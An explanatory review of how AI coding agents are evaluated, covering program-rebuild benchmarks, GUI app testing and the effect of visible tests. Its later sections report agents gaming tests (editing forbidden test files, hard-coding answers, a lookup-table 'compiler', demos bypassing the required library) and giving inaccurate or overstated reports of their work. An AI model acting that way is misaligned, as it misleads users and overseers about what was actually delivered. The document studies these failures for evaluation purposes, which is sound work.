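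The main difference is that the agent sees most of the tests. It also has a tool that runs its program on them and shows the results, which it can use as often as it wants. To keep agents from storing the expected answers in a table, Epoch AI holds out an average of 34% of the tests. Programs are scored on a separate system without the original program, which rules out wrappers. Epoch AI also explicitly told agents to cheat, and none succeeded against the current setup.

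The best-known result concerns gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer working without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best rebuilds passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed on an unusual case in a little-used command that edits dates. No agent had solved gotree in the strict sense of passing every test, though a user might never notice the failure. A single attempt at one of the largest programs cost $2,600 and ran for 19 days without human intervention.

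Epoch AI's current leaderboard is harder than the original experiment in some ways and easier in others. It leaves out the small programs and uses 15 medium and large ones. Agents must write each program in two languages, usually the popular Go and the much less common Ada. They get three attempts at each version, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per attempt. The original experiment covered all 25 programs and allowed 1 billion tokens for most of them, with no time limit. Epoch AI says that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable and that the benchmark is not fully solved.

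### Why the two benchmarks seemed to disagree

In May 2026, one benchmark's results showed that no model could rebuild any program, but another's showed that Claude Opus 4.7, the best model on the first benchmark, had taken 14 hours to rebuild a program that might take a person months.

| | ProgramBench, May 2026 | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 200, with a median of 8,635 lines | 25, chosen to be feasible |
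| Tests the agent can run | None | About two thirds |
| Limit on each attempt | 6 hours and 1,000 steps | 7 days and 10 billion tokens on the leaderboard |
| Cost | Model averages from $0.03 to $27 a task | $251 for gotree, $2,600 for one of the longest runs |
| A solved task | Passes every test | Passes every test |

Some of the disagreement comes from which result each team emphasized. Both count a task as solved only if the program passes every test, and the gotree rebuild failed one of 2,001. On ProgramBench, that result would have left the headline figure at 0% and placed gotree in the second column, among the programs that pass at least 95% of their tests. Epoch AI calls the rebuild near-perfect, which is a fair description.

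Differences in size explain less. ProgramBench includes very large programs such as FFmpeg, but gotree, which Opus 4.7 rebuilt for Epoch AI, is almost twice as long as ProgramBench's median program, so the model failed on many shorter programs. How the teams chose their programs probably matters more. Yang and colleagues note that MirrorCode's makers had vetted an early set of four by hand, keeping those that a human engineer could feasibly rebuild. Yang and colleagues considered such judgments too subjective and accepted any behavior that was consistent and observable. They did not study how people would do on their tasks, though Yang told Snorkel AI in June, "I can't implement FFmpeg from scratch in one month."

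ProgramBench also fits Epoch AI's criticism of benchmarks that spend $1 to $10 on tasks that would take a person weeks. Opus 4.7 cost an average of $3.81 per task there, and its gotree run cost about 66 times as much. ProgramBench's six-hour limit would have stopped that run less than halfway through.

Yang and colleagues reply that the limits made little difference, since agents chose to stop in 98.1% of runs. Most of the exceptions were runs by Claude Opus 4.6, which ran out of time on 29 of its 200 tasks. GPT-5.4 averaged only 16 model calls before declaring itself finished. Raising the limits alone would therefore have changed few of the results. But an agent that stops early may not know what it has missed. On MirrorCode it can run the visible tests, see that 300 of them fail, and carry on, whereas on ProgramBench it gets no such signal that six groups of functions are missing.

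The *SpecFirst* experiments support this explanation. Chen and colleagues had one agent explore the original program and write a detailed specification before a second agent wrote any code. With GPT-5.5, the average pass rate rose from 59% to 65%, and the share of programs passing at least 95% of their tests rose from 1.5% to 6.5%. They conclude that agents stop because they lack understanding, and that more computing power alone would not help. But their method uses extra computing power to explore the original, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of better understanding from that of more computing power. A cleaner experiment would give ProgramBench's agents two thirds of the tests and change nothing else.

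If models now pass 95% of the tests on most of ProgramBench's programs, as the later scores suggest, most of those programs must have been possible to rebuild. The remaining 5% of the tests could still include unfair ones, since models would be likely to fail those.

### Programs the model may remember

The original programs in ProgramBench and MirrorCode are all open source, so the models have probably read much of their code during training. Cutting off internet access doesn't remove what they learned. A model might recall the code itself, or it might recall from manuals and forum posts how the program behaves, which would help it guess what to test.

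Yang and colleagues tried to make recalled code less useful by requiring agents to write in a different language from the original. If the models had depended heavily on copying from memory, their scores would probably all have fallen. The scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 dropped noticeably, but those of the three GPT models rose by 4.2% and the others barely changed. The rule also increased the use of Python from 36% to 51% of runs, and some agents may have been better at Python than at the language they would have picked. A model can also translate code it remembers. The experiment therefore gives some reason to suspect that memory helped the two Opus models, but it cannot show that the others didn't use memory.

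Press (2026), one of ProgramBench's makers, argues that full-solve rates of about 0% at launch show that models do not memorize the answers. These rates show that no model could reproduce a whole program from memory accurately enough to pass every test. But remembering half a program could still raise the share of tests a model passes from 40% to 60% without producing a full solve. The argument also gets weaker as full-solve rates rise.

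Epoch AI screened its programs for signs that models had memorized them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on others that did, which is hard to explain if they relied mainly on memory. Epoch AI does not rule out that memorization helped. Requiring agents to write in Ada makes direct copying harder, and Epoch AI keeps three of its programs private. The best control would be a program whose source code has never been public, such as a tool a company wrote for its own staff. The company could run the whole procedure on it without showing anyone the code.

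Where the agent's knowledge came from matters to an evaluator who wants to predict how well an agent will build an unfamiliar program, but not to someone who just needs a working replacement for gotree.

### Software with no original

Most people who ask an agent for software want something that does not exist yet, but sometimes an existing program already does part of what they want. An evaluator can compare a new spreadsheet with an established one on the same formulas, or compare a new version of a product with the old version on everything that should stay the same. With both programs available, the evaluator can generate new test inputs indefinitely, as Regehr did with C compilers.

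The comparison works best when there is exactly one right output, and the programs in the two benchmarks tend to be of this kind. All are command-line programs, which mostly produce text. Yang and colleagues left out programs that need the internet, such as a chess client that finds opponents online. Graphical programs are harder to compare because two good browsers can draw the same page with slightly different spacing, and a test that requires an exact match would fail one of them.

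Rebuilding a program also spares the agent from deciding what the program should do, which is a large part of ordinary software work. Yang and colleagues liken running the original to asking a product manager what should happen when a user chooses a certain option. For gomplate or gotree, somebody settled those questions years ago, and the agent can find the answers by running the program. The to-do app has no original to run, so somebody still has to decide what should happen to Ana's and Ben's edits.

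## Testing apps through their controls

When web and mobile apps have no exact output to compare against, evaluators take a list of what users must be able to do and try each item in the running app.

### From a requirement to a verdict

Some items on the list are single controls, such as the Save button or the box for the due date. Others are workflows, such as adding an item, setting its due date to Friday, filtering by Friday, and finding the item there. An evaluator needs to test both, because a workflow can fail even when every control responds.

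For each item, the evaluator finds the control, uses it as a person would, and checks what changed. After someone saves "Buy milk", there are three places to look:

| On the page | In the database | After a reload | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item appears | Item is there | Item appears | None found |
| Item appears | Nothing | Nothing | The app never saves |
| Item appears | Item is there | Nothing | The app saves but does not load |
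| Nothing | Item is there | Item appears | The page does not update after a save |

An evaluator who looks only at the page cannot tell the first three rows apart, so checking the database as well helps to locate the fault. The reload check is stricter if the evaluator types something unlikely, such as "Buy 37 lemons", which rules out sample data that the app shows to everyone. Opening the app in a second browser also rules out data stored only in the first.

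### Scripts, AI testers and people

A *scripted probe* is a short program that operates a control and checks for a fixed sign of success. An *AI tester* is a model that looks at the screen, chooses what to click and reports what happened. A person with a checklist can also test the app.

| | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted probe | A lot of preparation, then almost free to repeat | Fails an app that does the job in an unexpected way |
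| AI tester | Little preparation, but every run uses a model | Overlooks faults, or blames the app for its own clumsy input |
| Person with a checklist | Hours of work for every app and every new version | Skips steps, and disagrees with other people on unclear items |

The scripts in OSWorld-Verified, which check whether AI agents have completed tasks in desktop software, make the first kind of error. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an audit of every run the scripts passed, which found no false passes. But the scripts wrongly failed about 35 runs, in some cases because the agent typed commands where the script required clicks.

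A test based on the wrong sign of success can fail working controls and pass broken ones. One way to test a link is to check whether the page's address changes. *VISTA* reports that this check agreed with human judgment only 50% of the time. Many modern apps replace the content without changing the address, and some change the address but show an error page. Checking whether the expected content appeared raised agreement to 88%.

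AI testers cope better with unexpected designs, but they miss many faults when nobody tells them what to look for. In *GUITAR-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted 95 faults in 20 web apps, confirmed that each fault was visible on screen, and had seven AI testers explore the apps. The testers found between 6.3% and 72.6% of the faults. The best one, Claude Code running Opus 5.5, reached nearly all the faulty parts of the apps but missed 26 faults. Some faults are hard to notice because the current screen looks normal and the problem appears on a different one. For example, Save might add an item to the main list but not to Friday's list. A tester with a list of requirements would probably miss fewer faults because it wouldn't have to guess what should happen.

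Written criteria seem to help. In *FRONTALK* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), models built websites over ten rounds of requests, and an AI tester had a written condition for passing and another for failing each test. Its verdicts matched people's 80.2% of the time. In *Cookie-Bench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge watched a recording of an AI tester using a page and gave the page an overall score for functionality, without a checklist specific to that page. When these scores were used to decide which of two pages worked better, the judge agreed with people 52.9% of the time. The two percentages measure different things, but the second is close to chance.

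In one *Cookie-Bench* example, the judge gave a Super Mario game 8 out of 8 for functionality based on its source code and a screenshot. It lowered the score to 7 after the AI tester played the game, on the grounds that Mario's jump was too short to cross the first gap. Yang and colleagues present this as a fault that only playing could reveal. But the published log of the tester's 27 actions contains only two jumps, both well before Mario reached the edge of the gap. The tester also pressed one key at a time, whereas a running jump needs two. Mario's jump may therefore be long enough. If the gap really is impossible to cross, 7 out of 8 is a generous score, because no player could get far.

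AI testers are cheap enough to repeat every old test after each change, which helps catch features that an agent has broken. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an older model, lost 21.4% of the behavior it had got right in earlier rounds, often by overwriting one feature with the next. When an AI tester rechecked all the earlier requests after each round and reported problems to the model, the loss fell to 0.4%.

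### Scoring placement and behavior

*VISTA* is the most detailed use of scripted probes so far. It uses the designs of ten web apps and eight Android apps, with 8,487 components marked by hand to show where each one belongs and what it should do. Agents received the designs and written requirements, and had to deliver a working app with a server and a database. They also had to give a few elements on each page fixed names to help the probes find things.

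Each component *i* that counts toward the score gets two marks between 0 and 1. The localization mark *Lᵢ* measures how well a control in the app matches the design in position and type. The behavior mark *Bᵢ* measures whether the control responds as it should, for example by accepting text, flipping a switch, opening a dialog or leading to another page. An app that does not start gets zero for everything. The joint score for *n* components is the mean of the products:

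S = (1/n) Σ LᵢBᵢ

Multiplying each component's placement and behavior marks before averaging gives credit only to components that are both well placed and working. Suppose a to-do app has a broken Save button in exactly the right place and a working Delete button far from where the design puts it. Its average placement and average behavior are both 0.5, but its joint score is 0. An app with a perfect Save button and no Delete button has the same two averages but a joint score of 0.5.

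*VISTA* tested 14 systems three times on every app. Each system was a model with a *scaffold*, the program that gives it tools and instructions. On the web apps, the systems averaged 0.642 for placement and 0.543 for behavior, and 13 of the 14 scored lower on behavior than on placement. Grok 4.6 had the best joint score, 0.553. GPT-6 Astra placed controls most accurately, at 0.756, but scored only 0.505 for behavior and came seventh overall. It came first on Android with a joint score of 0.378. The Android apps were much larger, averaging 72 screens compared with 12.6 pages for the web apps.

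In 44.5% of runs, the agents never opened the design images they had to reproduce. For the two models tested with and without the designs, adding screenshots and page structure changed the joint score by at most 0.023. The margins of error were around 0.1, so a moderate effect is still possible.

The reliability of the behavior scores depends on the probes. Three people looked at screenshots from before and after 24 probed interactions, and the probes agreed with them on 21 of them (88%). With so small a sample, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 96%. The probes are also fairly shallow. A Save button that displayed "Saved" but stored nothing would probably pass, because an appropriate response appears on the screen.

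### Why "at least one" figures run high

In an audit of 12 of the systems, *VISTA* found that 90.1% of the web apps had at least one control that did not respond. That figure depends heavily on how many controls each app has and how often the probes make mistakes, so it may not mean that nine in ten apps have a fault like Vib-OS's unresponsive New Folder button.

Suppose every control in an app works, but a probe wrongly reports a working control as dead with probability *e*. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among *n* controls is

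1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

The web apps have an average of 325 marked components. *VISTA* does not score clicks that have no defined result, but even if it scored no clicks at all, about 170 components per app would remain. The table gives the share of flawless apps that would appear to have a dead control:

| Controls tested | e = 0.1% | e = 0.5% | e = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (about one page) | 2.5% | 12% | 22% |
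| 170 | 16% | 57% | 82% |
| 325 | 28% | 80% | 96% |

A false alarm rate of 0.7% with 325 controls, or 1.4% with 170, would produce the 90.1% figure even if every control in every app worked. A check of 24 interactions is too small to show that the error rate is lower than that. *VISTA* attributes the remaining disagreements with people to unusual cases involving typed values. Some of these may be errors in the app's favor, so the actual false alarm rate is unknown.

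In practice, probe errors tend to cluster. For example, one pop-up that covers the page can make 50 buttons seem dead at once. For the same average error rate, clustering leaves more apps with no false alarms. The same arithmetic applies to real faults, so if each control had a 99% chance of working, most apps of this size would still contain a dead one, and few people would call those apps facades.

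Many of the audited apps probably do have dead controls, but the average behavior score of 0.543 is better evidence for this than the 90.1% figure, because a false alarm rate of 1% could lower an average by only about 0.01. An evaluator can make an "at least one" figure much more reliable with little extra work by having a person click the supposedly dead controls in each app until one is confirmed dead.

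### Whole workflows and reloads

*SWE-Recreation* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) tested whole workflows. An agent explored a running app using only the screen, a pointer and a keyboard, and then had to build its own version. The full benchmark has 54 apps, including versions of Trello, Spotify and Minesweeper, and 1,446 requirements that the agent never sees. Each requirement lists the steps to perform and the expected result, and layout and wording do not count.

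An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, carries out each workflow in the rebuilt app and must cite screenshots to support its grade. About one requirement in five involves data that must last. To give full credit on these, the judge needs evidence from before the data changes, after it changes, and after a reload or restart.

The judge gives each requirement one of four grades: full (1 point), partial (0.5), placeholder (0.25) or broken (0). Xu and colleagues ran five systems once each on 42 of the apps. The last row of the table is hypothetical.

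| System | Full | Partial | Placeholder | Broken | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.9% | 52.2% | 15.9% | 9.0% | 0.530 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 18.9% | 45.9% | 21.3% | 13.9% | 0.472 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 13.5% | 39.4% | 11.7% | 35.3% | 0.362 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 13.4% | 30.7% | 25.8% | 30.2% | 0.352 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.2% | 34.3% | 21.1% | 39.3% | 0.277 |
| A pure facade | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.250 |

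An app made entirely of placeholders would score 0.250, almost as much as Opus 4.8, which at least partly met 39.5% of the requirements. The share of requirements at each grade is therefore more informative than the score.

A low score can also mean that the agent never found a feature. A second AI judge, looking at images from the exploration, found evidence that Kimi K3 had reached only 37.7% of the required features and Opus 4.8 18.7%. Opus 4.8 took the fewest exploration steps, averaging 59 compared with 134 for Kimi K3. On *VISTA*'s web apps, where agents received the requirements in writing, Opus 4.8 came fifth of 14. Exploring too little may explain some of its poor result here, though the two benchmarks differ in many other ways.

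For Kimi K3, requirements that data persist scored 0.535, about the same as the 0.530 for all other requirements. Xu and colleagues point out that the two figures come from different sets of requirements, so they don't show that whatever works also survives a reload. Evidence of the judge's accuracy is also limited. Four experts reviewed 20 samples of its work and considered more than 95% of its judgments correct. If each sample was a single grade, all 20 must have been considered correct, which is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%.

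### What a picture leaves out

Comparing images takes much less work than clicking through an app. A common method uses CLIP, a model that turns an image into a list of numbers, so a program can calculate how similar two images are. When *VISTA* compared CLIP scores with people's ratings of how faithfully 20 generated apps followed their designs, it found almost no correlation (0.04). The localization score had a correlation of 0.66 on a sample of 40. Twenty apps are too few to be conclusive, but a plausible reason for the difference is that CLIP responds to the photographs on a page, which agents usually replace with their own.

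A better visual judge would solve that problem but still could not determine from screenshots what happens after a click. *State-Aware Generation of Deployable Websites from Visual Prototypes and Requirements* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop whose list page and product page both match the design perfectly, but where clicking on a product does not open its page.

*Vision2Web* (2026), a benchmark of websites built from designs, scores looks and function separately. For the visual score, an AI judge divides the design and the finished page into parts, such as the header and the main content, and rates how well each part matches. For the functional score, an AI tester follows workflows written by experts. At each step it receives a goal, guidance, the criteria for passing and a record of the earlier steps. It can check what the page displays, what the browser has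 stored and what the server sends back. The functional score is the percentage of steps that pass.

Pan and colleagues ran Claude Code on this benchmark with five older models. With GPT-5.1, it scored 22.4 out of 100 for looks and 62.7 for function on interactive sites without a server. Function also scored higher than looks with the other four models. In *VISTA*, by contrast, nearly every system scored higher for placement than for behavior. This is most likely because the scales differ. *Vision2Web*'s judge requires a close visual match, while *VISTA* gives credit for a control of the right type in roughly the right place. Neither gap can show whether agents are better at looks or at function, because the scores for the two aren't directly comparable.

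A more useful measure is how often a test fails after the tester has successfully operated the first control. On sites with a server and stored data, the tester got that far in about 31 of every 100 tests of Claude Code's work, and what lay behind the control failed in 69.3% of those. Pan and colleagues were promoting a competing tool, but its work also failed 44.4% of the time at this point. Some of these failures may have a common cause, since each test starts from the state the previous one left behind.

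### What the rules excuse

Every benchmark has rules about what an app may fake, and these rules determine how deep its tests go. In *FRONTALK*, the AI tester must not fail a site for showing placeholder data, images or videos. In one test, a blog's comment section passes if users can see a text box and a way to submit a comment, and fails if they cannot write or submit one. A site that accepted the comment and then discarded it would pass. A version of the to-do app that loses everything on a reload would pass a similar test.

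*Cookie-Bench* goes further by instructing its AI tester to assume that logins, stored data, payments and file uploads work, and not to try unusual inputs. It also instructs the judge not to score a fully built page too low just because none of its buttons work, and suggests 3 to 4 points out of 8. A complete facade can therefore earn up to half the marks for functionality. The human raters followed a stricter rule and still counted anything a page can do inside the browser, including storing data there. This may be one reason they so often disagreed with the AI judge.

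There are good reasons for such rules. In one of the two *Cookie-Bench* settings, every model had to deliver a single file with no server, so it would be unfair to fail the models for lacking a database. *VISTA* lets agents replace outside services such as payments with a clearly labeled demo mode, because the agents have no real accounts to connect to. But a functionality score can mislead when it is quoted without the rules behind it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 85.8 out of 100 for functionality when it built interactive apps for *Cookie-Bench* with a full set of tools, but that score does not measure whether the apps could keep a user's data.

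| Benchmark | What a feature must do to pass | What the tests leave out |
|---|---|---|
| *Cookie-Bench* | Respond sensibly on screen | Logins, stored data, outside services, file transfers |
| *FRONTALK* | Meet a written condition on screen | Whether data and media are real |
| *VISTA* | Respond in the way the design requires | Real outside services, logins and permissions |
| *Vision2Web*, sites with a server | Complete a step in a workflow, which may depend on stored data | Anything that needs two browser sessions at once |
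| *SWE-Recreation* | Complete a workflow and, for one requirement in five, survive a reload | Shared use, payments, live data, AI features |

*Cookie-Bench*, *FRONTALK* and *VISTA* mostly test the second of the to-do app's four depths, whether a button responds. *Vision2Web* and *SWE-Recreation* reach the third, whether data survives a reload. None of the five would show what happens when Ana and Ben save at the same time.

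## When the builder can see the tests

An agent that can run the tests while it works usually keeps changing the program until they pass. Human programmers do the same, and this often improves the program, but it also changes what a high score means.

Suppose people could do 1,000 different things with a to-do app, and an agent's first version handles 600 of them. An evaluator who tries 50 of the 1,000, chosen at random, will find that about 30 work, and that 60% rate is a fair estimate for the whole app. Now suppose the agent can run those same 50 tests and repairs every failure, so that all 50 pass. If each repair fixes only the case in the test, the app handles about 620 things. If the repairs fix underlying causes, it might handle 900, but the evaluator can't distinguish the two cases from the test results.

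Held-out tests give the evaluator a fair sample again, but only while they stay hidden. If the evaluator tells the agent which held-out tests it failed, those tests are no longer hidden.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents pass tests dishonestly. It alters existing coding benchmarks so that the tests contradict the instructions. In one task, a function has to count certain integers. The right answer for one input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The agents were told to follow the instructions rather than the tests, so any agent that passed had disobeyed.

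OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of such tasks when they came from real software projects, but only 2.9% when they were short programming puzzles. Some agents edited the test files, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote code that recognized the test's input, or returned an object programmed to count as equal to anything. A few wrote code that counted how often the test had called a function, so that it could return two different results for the same input.

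The rates are out of date because they come from 2025 models, but the countermeasures are still instructive. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but it also lowered scores on the ordinary, solvable versions of the tasks. Making the test files read-only preserved those scores and kept agents from editing the tests, but it didn't prevent the other ways of cheating. When two tests contradicted each other, letting the agent stop and report the problem to a person reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%. This suggests that agents cheat partly because they have no accepted way to report that a task is impossible.

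The design rules out lack of ability as an explanation for a pass, but it does not show how often agents cheat when an honest solution exists.

### Testing features in combination

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that do have an honest solution. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference program) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). Each task comes with a written specification, visible tests that check one feature at a time, and held-out tests that combine features.

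In the database task, for example, visible tests check separately that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test combines all three in one query. The held-out tests are meant to add no new requirements, because the specification already says the features must work together. For the to-do app, the visible tests might check due dates and the Friday filter separately, while a held-out test would move an item from Friday to Monday and check that it no longer appears in Friday's list.

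Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

Δ = s_visible − s_held-out

where each *s* is a pass rate. The reference program for each task passes both sets of tests, so a gap of zero is possible.

In about 2,000 runs, agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely. For Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, the average gap between visible and held-out scores was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search strategies for choosing which version of a program to improve next.

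Zhao and colleagues also report that the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. In the main text, they give the figure as 27 and explain that it describes the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. By that estimate, the 90th percentile would be about 50 points higher for the kernel than for the JSON parser. But the fit has an R² of 0.21, so length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Length may also be a proxy for difficulty, since the longest programs include compilers and an operating system. The trend is a reason to test large programs more thoroughly, but it cannot predict the gap for a particular program.

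### Gaming the tests or failing at the task

Zhao and colleagues argue that a correct program passes both sets of tests, so any gap between the results shows that the agent gamed the visible tests. But the same gap would appear if the agent tried to build the whole system and got only the parts working, which is a simpler explanation.

In one of their cases, the agent was clearly gaming the tests. Asked to write a C compiler, it ran the visible test programs through GCC, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and delivered a "compiler" that looked up the answers. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program discarded the real compiler because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

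Such cases were rare. Far more often, agents wrote separate code for each feature without connecting the features to each other. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code could not find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate. They also found smaller gaps between visible and held-out results in more capable models, which fits that explanation.

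A large gap between visible and held-out scores can also appear in a program that nobody fitted to the visible tests. The developers of Anthropic's C compiler never used SpecBench's tests, yet the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all of the roughly 50 failures involved programs with errors that a C compiler should reject, such as a call with too many arguments. The GCC tests that guided the compiler's development contained only valid programs. Zhao and colleagues count this gap as reward hacking too, but it looks more like the result of an ordinary omission in the GCC tests.

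Small gaps are normal. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, most runs did at least slightly worse on held-out data. Runs that an AI judge labeled as reward hacking had much larger gaps, but the judge had seen the held-out scores, so the larger gaps don't independently confirm its labels.

To find out whether better tests would help, Zhao and colleagues showed agents some tests that combined features and kept the held-out tests the same. The database gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agents could do the work on that task once they had tests to guide them. But the task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth 9 points. The C compiler's gap grew by 25 points, and several others barely changed. For those tasks, they conclude that the combinations are probably just hard to build.

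The following measurements would help to separate the two explanations:

| Measurement | Suggests gaming | Suggests inability |
|---|---|---|
| Have the same agent build the program without any tests | It does better on the held-out tests than it did with visible tests | It does no better |
| Write new tests of single features, as easy as the visible ones | The program fails them | The program passes them |
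| Ask the agent directly to make the features work together | It soon succeeds | It keeps trying and fails |
| Read the code and the record of the agent's work | Stored answers, or code that recognizes test inputs | A real but incomplete attempt |

The second row would expose the lookup table immediately, and MirrorCode's held-out tests serve the same purpose. The third is less decisive because an agent that succeeds when asked may just have overlooked the requirement before.

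Someone who needs a working database has the same problem whichever explanation is right. The explanation matters more for predicting what later models will do. More capable models should get better at combining features, but they may also get better at finding shortcuts.

### A perfect score and an unused library

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) ran agents on one task, with and without tests. The agents had to rebuild Microsoft's table component for web pages, which has features such as sorting, row selection, column resizing and keyboard navigation. The original is written for React, a framework for building web interfaces. The agents' version had to work in Angular, another framework, and be a library, meaning a set of parts that other programmers could use in their own apps.

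Ma and colleagues had 222 browser tests, all of which the original passes. A browser test needs a page to act on, so these run on a demo app that displays the table. They check what the demo does, so the results don't show whether the code responsible is in the library or in the demo itself.

GitHub's Copilot agent did the task 18 times, three times with each of two models under each of three conditions. In the first condition, the agent had no tests. In the second, it could run the tests but saw only each test's name and result, and it was told to treat the tests as an aid and not as the goal. In the third, it could run the tests under looser instructions without that warning. Ma and colleagues then examined four features in each run and counted those for which the demo bypassed the library.

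| | No tests | Tests with a warning | Tests without the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7: tests passed | 177, 165, 189 | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 222, 222 |
| Features bypassing the library | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5: tests passed | 148, 166, 173 | 221, 222, 161 | 222, 221, 221 |
| Features bypassing the library | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 0 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the tests, all six agents delivered real but incomplete libraries. They wrote small unit tests that did not cover the interactive behavior. None supplied a demo that the browser tests could use, so Ma and colleagues wrote one for each library. The zeros in that column partly result from this method, since the demos were designed to call the library. One demo at first supplied keyboard navigation that the library lacked, and the score fell from 170 to 148 when Ma and colleagues removed that navigation.

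Of the 12 agents that had access to the tests, 11 ran them, and those 11 all scored 221 or 222. In seven of the 11 runs, the demo did its own sorting, selecting or resizing, while the library's version was unused or did not exist. One agent delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. The agent that never ran the tests built a real library and scored 161.

GPT-5.5 built a library every time it had no tests, so inability cannot explain why one was missing when it could see them. But the model may have been unable to deliver both a working library and a near-perfect score, which could explain part of the result. No GPT-5.5 library that a demo fully relied on passed more than 173 of the 222 tests. Claude delivered both in four runs, and access to the tests seems to have helped a great deal. Its libraries in those runs passed all 222 tests, compared with at most 189 when it had no tests.

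Ma and colleagues do not call this reward hacking, because the tests were valid and a correct library would pass them all. The behavior still fits the broader sense of the term, because the score was meant to reward a working library. One GPT-5.5 agent wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", where the harness is the program that runs the tests. That agent's library could draw a table but could not sort it, select rows or resize columns.

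The sample is small, with one component, one agent product and three runs in each cell of the table. GPT-5.5 bypassed its library in five of the six runs with tests, and Claude did so in two of six. If the two models were equally likely to do this, chance would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. The experiment shows that a perfect score can hide a missing deliverable, but not how often this happens elsewhere.

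### Disabling a component to see what breaks

Ma and colleagues first searched each demo's code for calls to the library. They then confirmed their findings with a *no-op ablation*, replacing a component with code that does nothing and checking whether any test fails.

For example, two runs with perfect scores, one by Claude and one by GPT-5.5, passed all 29 tests of column resizing. Both libraries had a function that records a column's new width. Ma and colleagues made this function return immediately without recording anything. In Claude's version, 12 of the 29 tests then failed because the demo depended on the library to change the widths. In GPT-5.5's version, all 29 still passed because the demo had its own resizing code and never called the library's.

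The procedure needs only the source code and a set of tests:

1. Choose a feature, run the tests that cover it on the unchanged program, and record which ones pass.
2. Find the function in the component that does the feature's essential work, such as storing the new column width.
3. Replace the body of the function with code that does nothing. Keep its name, inputs and type of output, so that the program still compiles.
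4. Rebuild the program, make sure that the tests are running on the new build, and run them again.
5. Do the same to a component that is known to be in use, as a control. Some tests should fail.
6. Restore the original code.

The control is necessary because an unchanged score could mean either that the program does not use the component or that the tests do not check what the component does. In the resizing example, the same 29 tests detected the missing function in Claude's version, so they could have detected it in GPT-5.5's. An evaluator with only one program can instead disable the code that seems to produce the result, in this case the demo's own resizing function, and confirm that tests fail.

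Ma and colleagues disabled 15 components. Disabling the 12 that had looked unused did not change the scores. Disabling the three controls made 12 of 29, 15 of 34 and 7 of 34 tests fail. The agreement between the two methods is good evidence that the 12 components were unused, but not that they were broken. To find out whether they were broken, an evaluator would have to connect each one to a new demo, as Ma and colleagues did for the libraries built without tests.

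Mutants contain deliberate faults that help to judge the tests. A no-op is a cruder fault of this kind, but it can be used to find which part of a program is really producing the behavior.

### What an agent's own report is worth

The agents' final messages in these runs were no more reliable than the scores. The GPT-5.5 agent that delivered one file and no library reported that it had implemented standalone table parts, sorting, selection and resizing, and that all the tests passed.

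Such reports are common in ordinary work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from programmers' real sessions with agents and compared each with the record of what the agent had done. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%). They counted a claim as unfaithful if the evidence contradicted it or if it went beyond the evidence, so some unfaithful claims may have happened to be true. Their published accuracy figures for their detection methods imply that about one in five of the individual claims they could settle was unfaithful.

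They also examined 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. This sample includes only problems that users noticed, so the proportion could be different among unnoticed ones.

Agents that made false claims had often done real work. One merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded to the wrong place, and the change reached the right one only after the user questioned the report. Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it belonged to and said the plugin should start normally, but it froze when the user tried it. A third said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page, but it had built a "Load more" button instead.

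Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions and found that the agent reported inaccurately on its own work in 22.6% of the episodes in which a developer objected to something it had done. Between February 2025 and April 2026, such episodes became rarer, but a growing share of them involved inaccurate reports. False reports may therefore have become either more or less frequent overall.

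A controlled experiment helps evaluators better judge how much to trust a claim of completeness. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running 12 models to review collections of files and checked which files they had opened. A file counted if the agent had read a single distinctive line of it, but agents still missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 409 of those 774 runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 213 it did not mention the gap.

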